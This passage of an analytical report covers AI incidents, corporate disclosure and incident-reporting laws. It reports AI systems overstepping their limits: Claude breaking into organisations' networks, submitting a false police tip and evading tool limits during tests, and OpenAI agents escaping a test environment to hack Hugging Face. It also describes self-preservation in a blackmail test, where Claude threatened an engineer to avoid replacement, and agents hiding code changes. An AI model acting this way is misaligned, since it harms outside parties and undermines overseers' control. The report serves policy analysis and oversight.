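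The Commission was reluctant at first. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told members of parliament that existing laws were enough to secure a degree of compliance. Michael McNamara, one of the parliament's lead negotiators, later told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law" and that a bill called the Digital Omnibus was a chance to fill it.

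Supporters of a ban were lucky that the bill was already under negotiation when the public became angry. The Commission had proposed it shortly before the scandal to simplify the AI rules for businesses. Parliament and the member states agreed on the ban on 7 May (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026), and it began to apply on 2 December.

The law bans AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

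Köver explains that the ban also covers general-purpose chatbots unless they have adequate safeguards. This closes the gap that left the standalone Grok app outside the Digital Services Act. But the ban may miss many of the images that caused the scandal. A picture of a woman in a bikini is humiliating if she never agreed to it, but it doesn't obviously show her intimate parts or a sexual act. Regulators and courts will have to decide how broadly to interpret those terms, and what counts as an adequate safeguard, given that users can get around OpenAI's and Google's safeguards too.

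Enforcement falls mainly to national authorities, and small websites with no reputation to protect are the hardest to act against. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect. That is too soon to judge the law, but a study that Fontana and colleagues cite found that new rules in the United States hadn't reduced activity on three forums where people made such images. The Commission has turned to companies that are easier to reach, asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep these apps off their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

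### Cosmetic at first, then partly substantive

X's warning to users was cosmetic. The paywall reduced the number of images, but people could still make them for free by other routes, and paying customers could carry on. The block of 14 January was a substantive but incomplete fix for Grok's public account. After it, outsiders saw Grok refuse requests it had previously accepted. X announced nothing comparable for the Grok app and website that month, and anyone could still make such images there and post them anywhere.

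It is less clear whether the improvement has lasted. Ofcom's chair told a parliamentary committee in October that X "has changed", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), but he was speaking about online safety in general. Ofcom also planned its own tests of Grok on X for February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, but didn't mention the results in its October update. Fontana and colleagues' figures end on 27 March. Another research team could now repeat their sampling and put the same requests to the app, using photographs of adults who had agreed to it.

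## Hiding and disclosing incidents: Cruise in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026

Anyone on X could see the images Grok was posting, so X could hardly deny them. In most incidents, though, only the company has the full record, and it has to decide how much to reveal. In 2023 Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), left the worst part of a crash out of its account and lost its permits three weeks later. In October 2026 Anthropic published a list of actions its model Claude had wrongly taken on real websites, including some that people outside the company might never have noticed.

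### The crash and the missing half of the story

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, knocking her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

The dragging reflected much worse on Cruise than the first collision did. A person had caused the collision, and even a good driver might not have avoided it, but the dragging was an error by the taxi's software. Engineers who examined the crash for Cruise found that the software had mistaken it for a side impact and pulled over, which is usually sensible after a side impact.

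In this case, bad publicity made the company less open. Cruise told reporters that the taxi had braked aggressively but left out the dragging, and it showed them a video that ended before the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate, attributed the omission in its *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024) to the leaders' fixation on correcting news stories that wrongly blamed the taxi for the first collision. Cruise's leaders kept giving out the incomplete version after they knew about the dragging.

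Accounts differ on what regulators saw. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote in its suspension order of 24 October 2023 that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop and hadn't mentioned any further movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff had meant to let the full video "speak for itself" in meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Either way, Cruise's staff knew about the dragging and didn't mention it.

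Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive anyone. However, Cruise had sent the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, a written report that omitted the dragging. In November 2024 the US Attorney's Office in San Francisco announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, so the prosecutors' account deserves more weight where the two differ.

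| Date | Official body | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspends its driverless permits |
| October 2023 | California Public Utilities Commission | Suspends its permit to carry passengers without a driver |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and a plan to correct its reporting |
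| November 2024 | US Attorney's Office | $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement |

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, very little compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt the company much more. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff the next month. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the concealment was probably only part of the reason.

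The DMV might have suspended Cruise's permits even if the company had told the truth. It gave two main grounds, that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and honesty would have removed only the second. But honesty would have let Cruise present the dragging together with a repair. In November 2023 the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. This addressed the fault, but the cars were already off the road, so nobody could measure how well the change worked in ordinary service.

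### Claude and the Philadelphia police

An OpenAI incident led to Anthropic's disclosures. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests. According to Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026), it went through 141,006 evaluations and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the networks of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

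That check had missed a batch of transcripts, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. A wider search found another break-in, from January. In all four cases, Claude's instructions had wrongly described its environment as a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

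That partly excuses the model, but Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked after researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, and unlikely in ordinary use. It released the transcript so others could examine it.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was meant to require a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact to be "minimal" and the cases much less severe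 than the earlier break-ins.

The best-known case happened on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form as if it might have information about a case. The tip could have wasted detectives' time or raised a family's hopes, but the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Under the OECD's definitions, this made it a hazard rather than an incident.

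The police were still angry, and called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable in a statement quoted in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. CBS News (2026), in its story on the "false homicide tip", reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, but Landymore gives the date as 8 October.

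Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, an important difference from Cruise, where staff knew about the dragging within hours. Not noticing the tip sooner is still a serious failing, because a company that lets a model fill in forms on random websites ought to monitor what it sends. The nine days after Anthropic knew are harder to excuse. The police discovered that the tip had gone to spam only when they looked for it after Anthropic's call, so until then, for all Anthropic knew, detectives could have been following a false lead.

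Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. It also said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. The cutoff took effect at once and should prevent a repeat of the Philadelphia case. But it doesn't cover employees' everyday use of Claude, which produced some of the incidents, or use by customers. Evaluations without internet access may also miss faults that appear only on real websites. The change in training could help everyone who uses Claude, but only later tests can show whether it worked.

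Readers also have to take much of the October account on trust, because Anthropic judged the severity of its own model's actions and withheld the names of the organisations. It did so at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia is the exception, since the police issued their own statement and could comment publicly on the company's conduct. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials had also met Anthropic's representatives.

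### How the headlines treated the disclosure

Only one of seven English-language headlines about the October disclosure mentioned that the tip had gone to spam. It was on a local television station's story, *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* (O'Mara, 2026), and also mentioned that the tip came from a test. The headline *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) mentioned tests but not the tip. The headlines from Fortune, CBS News, Rosenberg and Landymore mentioned neither the test nor the spam filter, although Landymore's article explained both.

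The seventh, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026), was the most alarming. It mentioned testing in the summary below the headline. "Break into" is stronger than anything in Anthropic's own list of behaviours, but running commands on someone else's server through a software flaw is close to that. Leaving "test" out of the headline also matters less here than it would for a laboratory experiment, because the websites were real.

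Some outlets treated Anthropic's precaution as evidence against it. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) said in its headline that the company was disconnecting its evaluations from the internet until it could guarantee control of its agents. Сизов's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026) went further, saying in its Ukrainian headline that Anthropic cannot reliably control them. That is a fair inference from the company's statement, but a rival that had the same problem and left its models online would not have prompted such a headline.

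### The blackmail test of May 2025

Headlines about an earlier Anthropic disclosure were more misleading, because nothing had happened to a real person. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with a safety document, the *System Card* (2025), which for the first time assessed in detail whether the model might act against its developers' wishes. In one test, Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Researchers had built the scenario so that Claude could either accept being replaced or blackmail the engineer, and it often threatened to reveal the affair.

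The BBC ran the headline "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and TechCrunch reported in its headline that the model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline. Both outlets explained in their articles, but not in their headlines, that the engineer and the company were invented. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily have believed Claude had blackmailed an Anthropic employee.

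The omission persisted in later coverage. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* doesn't mention an experiment in its headline, although the article describes a controlled test set at a fictional company. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* covered a different Anthropic study. Its headline said that "AI" had hidden dangerous intent 70 percent of the time, although the AI was an experimental model.

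The Jerusalem Post did explain that the blackmail took place in a simulated company, but it misreported the frequency, saying that misconduct occurred in up to 96 percent of "tested scenarios". The figure comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a follow-up study that Anthropic published in June 2025, where Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of repeated runs of a single scenario. Researchers designed the scenario to provoke bad behaviour, so, as with OpenAI's difficult test conversations, the figure doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

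In the same study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also chose blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. The story still became known as a story about Claude because Anthropic had tested its own model first and published the result.

The disclosure had some benefit. Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and said it had removed the problem from newer models. A post on the company's Alignment Science Blog also reports substantial progress on the original tests. But a developer may fix only what a famous test measures, as may have happened with facial analysis. The same post describes other failures, such as agents altering records or hiding a code change. The progress is also weak evidence that publicity leads developers to fix faults, since Anthropic's researchers had found this one before any journalist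 wrote about it.

### Why a careful company can look dangerous

The number of incidents a company publishes depends on how many it has and how hard it looks for them. The two developers in this example are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that really happened | 20 | 100 |
| Share of its records it checks | 100% | 10% |
| Share of incidents it spots in those records | 80% | 80% |
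| Incidents it finds and publishes | 16 | 8 |

Developer B has five times as many incidents as developer A but appears half as dangerous, and it would appear perfectly safe if it stopped checking for incidents.

Hospitals have the same problem. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure*, studied dangerous blood clots after surgery in more than 2,700 American hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least for clots reported 5.0 per 1,000 patients, and the quarter that scanned most reported 13.5, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. Hospitals that took more precautions against clots also tended to report slightly more of them, so a patient who chose a hospital by its clot rate could have ended up with worse care.

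Anthropic's own searches show the effect on a small scale. The first found three break-ins and the wider one found a fourth, although Claude had behaved no worse in the meantime. The rate fell from about one in 47,000 (three in 141,006 evaluations) to about one in 120 million (four in 481 million transcripts). It fell because the second search covered far more records, including many in which a break-in was much less likely, not because Claude had become thousands of times safer.

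A company that publishes a count of incidents should therefore say which records it searched and how. Journalists could then ask its competitors whether they have done the same search. When AP reported the Philadelphia case, it mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. As more companies publish such reports, each report should stand out less.

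### Whether honesty pays

We know that Cruise hid an incident because it was caught. Companies that hide an incident successfully don't appear in the comparison, so Cruise's losses are only limited evidence that companies should confess.

Research on hacked companies has this limitation too. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne compared attacks that American companies disclosed with attacks that the companies withheld but other people later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent after the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6 percent in the month when a withheld attack came to light. Investors may have been punishing the secrecy, but some of the difference probably reflects greater damage, because companies have more reason to hide their worst attacks. The study also couldn't include attacks that nobody discovered.

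Medicine offers somewhat better evidence, because hospitals have adopted openness as a policy for all their errors. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical mistakes and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) reports that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits, and that the cost of claims also fell. Claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the policy may not explain the whole decline. Still, the result makes it unlikely that disclosure caused the surge in lawsuits that many doctors had feared.

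An AI developer can't count on the same result, because anyone can read the report it publishes, including competitors and people thinking of suing it. A hospital tells one patient in private and can apologise and pay compensation.

The decision to disclose also depends on how likely the incident is to become public anyway. Suppose disclosure would cost a company $1 million in bad publicity, and being caught hiding the incident would cost $20 million. Silence is cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is below 5 percent. Cruise was likely to be caught, because the crash happened on a city street and regulators could demand the full video. The false tip was sitting in a police spam folder with nothing to connect it to Anthropic. If Anthropic had kept quiet, it would very probably have avoided the police's criticism and most of the headlines.

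Developers are penalised most for disclosing near misses and faults that only they can see. Anthropic had other reasons to publish, such as its reputation for openness and the chance that the government agencies would find traces of Claude's activity themselves. Companies without those reasons have little to gain from disclosing such cases unless the law requires it.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

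Employees often know about an incident long before regulators do, which can make it riskier for a company to stay silent. But they don't always speak up. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the company's meeting with the DMV.

A dispute over what OpenAI staff may tell outsiders became public in October 2026. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

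OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

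The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI objected to how he did it but gave him no further details. The researchers' letter said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

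Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reasons to keep some technical details from an outside evaluator, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help the evaluator. Outsiders can't judge whether there was a breach, or how serious it was, without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policy said. OpenAI could let an independent person examine the messages and publish a conclusion without revealing the confidential parts.

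The three researchers also warned of a "chilling" effect on their former colleagues (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Nobody has measured this effect, and they have an interest in emphasising it. But it could occur even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. An employee who doesn't know which message to METR led to Korbak's dismissal may decide it is safest to send none. OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling its staff exactly what they may share with an outside investigator, and by letting the investigator see those instructions.

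## Incident reporting rules and how they could be improved

Several governments now require AI developers to report some incidents that they might otherwise not disclose. But these laws don't cover most of the harms that have made the news, and the public databases meant to cover the rest take most of their cases from newspapers.

### Databases built from the news

Researchers who study AI incidents rely mainly on three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined them into a set of 9,705 entries, with 7,027 from the OECD, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. Each entry rests on a news article, so the set doesn't cover faults that companies find and fix in private.

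The three databases collect cases differently. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 84 percent of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors send in stories they happen to come across. The OECD takes groups of related articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. AIAAIC also accepts submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which covers only an event that "becomes public", so a harm that a company has kept secret doesn't count.

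The databases therefore reflect what reporters and editors chose to cover. If newspapers seldom write about over-reliance on chatbots, as Allaham and colleagues found, the databases will contain few cases of it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, points out that the databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. The study links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That may be because OpenAI has more users or more reporters watching it, not because its products are more dangerous.

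The same event can also appear many times. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. Duplicates occur partly because the monitor groups articles within a four-day window, while a lawsuit produces stories for months.

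The AI Incident Database has the opposite problem, because a single entry can represent thousands of events. The same search found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of users with signs of suicidal thinking and the other about harmful chatbot characters.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to notice the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the database's editors have to find the report and accept it as within scope. If, hypothetically, half of all cases passed each step, one in 64 would reach the database. Better editing can improve only the last two steps, but reporting laws can improve the earlier ones if they apply to the right events.

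### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
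2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. This means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime or escape from control.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

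New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
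| California, companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | No single incident; companies count referrals to crisis services | Yearly, from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | The office posts the data online |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A state oversight office | No individual reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | No duty to publish |
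| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | The same kinds of serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | No duty to publish |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time as New York's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states together because all combine safety frameworks with incident reporting. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which no other state had done as of July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

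The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they would start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models already apply.

California's penalties are modest. A developer with annual revenue over $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

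As of early December 2026, none of these laws appears to have led to a published incident report or summary. California exempts the reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), officials may share them with the governor and legislators, but even those copies may be redacted if companies claim trade secrecy. The state's reporting portal, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, accepts confidential reports from developers and the public and lists no incidents. The state's first annual summary, due in 2027, will show whether it has received any reports.

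### Deaths that don't count

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine died before SB 53 took effect, but California probably wouldn't require a report of a similar death today. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and nobody has alleged that stolen weights were involved. "Out of control" more naturally describes a system that its developer can't stop or restrain, though a lawyer might argue that it also covers a chatbot that ignores its developer's safety rules. New York's shorter deadline makes no difference, because its definition has the same gap. A company such as Character.AI may not have trained a large enough model for either law to apply.

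SB 53, California's AI safety law, didn't cover the best-known incident of the kind its drafters had in mind. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the state said the event fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law. In November a state report recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The legislature would still have to act on these recommendations.

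California's companion-chatbot law applies to the right products, but it will require companies to report how often they referred users to a crisis service, not how many users came to harm. Referrals are a poor measure of harm because a high number could mean that a company detects distress well or that many of its users are in distress.

The EU's definition is the most useful here because it includes any death that an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to. If a teenager in France died after months of conversations like Adam Raine's, OpenAI would probably have to tell the AI Office, provided the company accepted that ChatGPT had contributed. Its report could also be quite informative. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that, under a draft of the EU's code of practice, developers would report the chain of events and the outputs that led to the harm. But the developer of a companion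 app that runs on a smaller model would probably not have to report such a death, since the EU doesn't generally class these apps as high-risk.

Even a broad definition of a reportable incident doesn't help if the developer never learns of the death. Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT came to light only months after she died, and her parents didn't sue. Reporting deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident, and a company can't tell from a user's inactivity whether she has died or lost interest. Families, doctors and coroners should therefore be able to report a death to the regulator, which could ask the developer to preserve and examine the records.

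### Grading the cause

Drug regulators have long dealt with a similar uncertainty. When a patient dies a week after taking a new medicine, the cause may be the medicine or the illness it was meant to treat. Doctors can report the death without knowing which, and an assessor then grades how likely it is that the medicine was the cause. The World Health Organization's scale has four main grades, which would work for chatbots with some adjustment.

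| Grade | What it requires | How it might apply to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the problem, and it eases when the patient stops the drug | Rarely achievable |
| Probable | The timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the problem eases after stopping | A man with no psychiatric history or drug use loses his delusion soon after giving up the chatbot |
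| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the problem | The London patient whose delusions ChatGPT affirmed after he had taken magic mushrooms |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable and other explanations are plausible | A woman has one short conversation about recipes, months before a relapse |

Two further labels cover cases where the assessor needs more information or can't get it.

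After a death, no one can carry out the most informative test of cause, which is to see whether the person improves when they stop using the chatbot. Most chatbot-linked suicides would therefore be graded no higher than "possible". That grade covers only the cause of the death, so a record should describe the system's behaviour separately.

### What many reports can show

Regulators also look for patterns across thousands of reports. One of their standard tools is the *reporting odds ratio*, which shows whether a particular harm makes up an unusually large part of the complaints about one product. In the formula, *a* and *b* are the reports about the product that do and don't concern the harm, and *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other products:

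reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

Suppose a regulator has received 1,100 complaints about chatbots, 100 of them about one companion app.

| | Self-harm | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| The companion app | 20 | 80 |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 900 |

The ratio is (20 × 900) ÷ (80 × 100), or 2.25. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.8, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A regulator would have good reason to investigate the app, but couldn't conclude that it more than doubles the risk of self-harm, because the ratio doesn't account for the number of users. An app that works well in every other way will have few other complaints, and that alone raises its ratio.

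News coverage can distort the ratio through *notoriety bias*, in which publicity about a harm increases reports of it, whether or not the harm has become more common. The next table keeps the other complaints at 80 and 900 and assumes that coverage triples the self-harm reports about the product covered. The true amount of self-harm is the same in every row.

| News coverage | Self-harm reports, companion app | Self-harm reports, other chatbots | Reporting odds ratio |
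|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 | 2.25 |
| About the companion app | 60 | 100 | 6.75 |
| About chatbots in general | 60 | 300 | 2.25 |
| About the other chatbots | 20 | 300 | 0.75 |

Publicity about chatbots in general affects both groups equally, so it leaves the ratio unchanged. This is the method's main advantage over a simple count. Publicity about a single product does change the ratio. The last row is the most worrying for AI because most stories about self-harm concern ChatGPT and Character.AI. A small companion app could look safer than average just because nobody has written about it.

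A regulator can reduce the bias from publicity by recording both when each event happened and when the report arrived. It can then calculate the ratio using only reports that arrived before the first big news story. If the ratio was already high, publicity can't have caused it. If it was normal and then jumped because people reported events from previous years, publicity is the more likely explanation.

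### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The crash helped persuade the US government to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports of near misses and mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and alerts airlines and officials to dangers. NASA has no power to punish anyone. Unless a report involves an accident or a crime, the aviation regulator generally can't use it against the person who sent it, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid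 a penalty.

AI has no widely adopted equivalent of aviation's reporting system, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Suppose an engineer at a chatbot company discovers that an update has stopped alerts from reaching the parents of distressed teenagers, and a colleague fixes the fault before anyone is hurt. SB 53 doesn't require the company to report this, and the company has no reason to publicise it. Under an aviation-style system, the engineer could tell an independent body, which would remove the company's name and advise other developers to check their own alerts.

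SB 53 protects employee whistleblowers only if their work concerns critical safety incidents and they have good reason to suspect a breach of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. The law lists the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company as protected recipients. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, the organisation central to OpenAI's dispute with its three dismissed researchers.

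Confidential reports are good for discovering faults and poor for counting them, because the number also depends on how willing pilots are to write.

### Injuries per million miles

Robotaxi crash reports would be more useful if they included mileage. Since 2021, NHTSA, the road safety regulator that fined Cruise, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the data. It doesn't require them to report miles driven, so the company with the most cars on the road tends to have the most crashes in the data.

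Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, publishes its mileage, which lets researchers calculate crash rates. In a study of its first 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. A later study covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers did.

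Critics have questioned the human crash rate used in this comparison. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so researchers have to adjust the rate upwards. If a third of injury crashes went unreported, the true human rate would be one and a half times the police figure. Waymo also chose where and when its cars would drive, and early on it mostly avoided motorways and snow. Its researchers tried to compare the cars with human drivers on the same streets, but they work for the company whose safety they were measuring. That is less of a problem because the underlying crash data is public, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

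Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. By February 2026 Waymo's cars had driven over 200 million miles without a driver, according to a company post that Mengesha and colleagues cite. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average human driving would lead to two or three deaths over that distance. One death more or fewer would change the rate a great deal.

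A low injury rate can also hide a hazard that hasn't injured anyone yet. In 2025 cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded Waymo's cars driving past while the buses were stopped for children. Waymo recalled its software that December. The violations didn't raise the company's injury rate, so regulators need reports of near misses as well as injury rates per mile.

### A first attempt at a rate for chatbots

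Mengesha and colleagues tried to calculate a comparable rate for chatbots. They estimated the number of conversations in which American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the number of those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Of these, conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
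| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of harmful responses still rose by two-thirds. Readers would need both the number of incidents and the rate to see the improvement and the growing harm.

The estimated levels are much less reliable than the estimated direction of change. Mengesha and colleagues took the share of harmful conversations from OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult test conversations, so the share in ordinary use was probably far lower. They also had to assume that other companies' chatbots performed like ChatGPT and had the same proportion of users at risk. Their model gave a 59 percent probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell and a 10 percent probability that both had grown, with the remaining 32 percent inconclusive. Developers could replace most of these assumptions with measurements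 if a law required them to.

### Proposals for a common form

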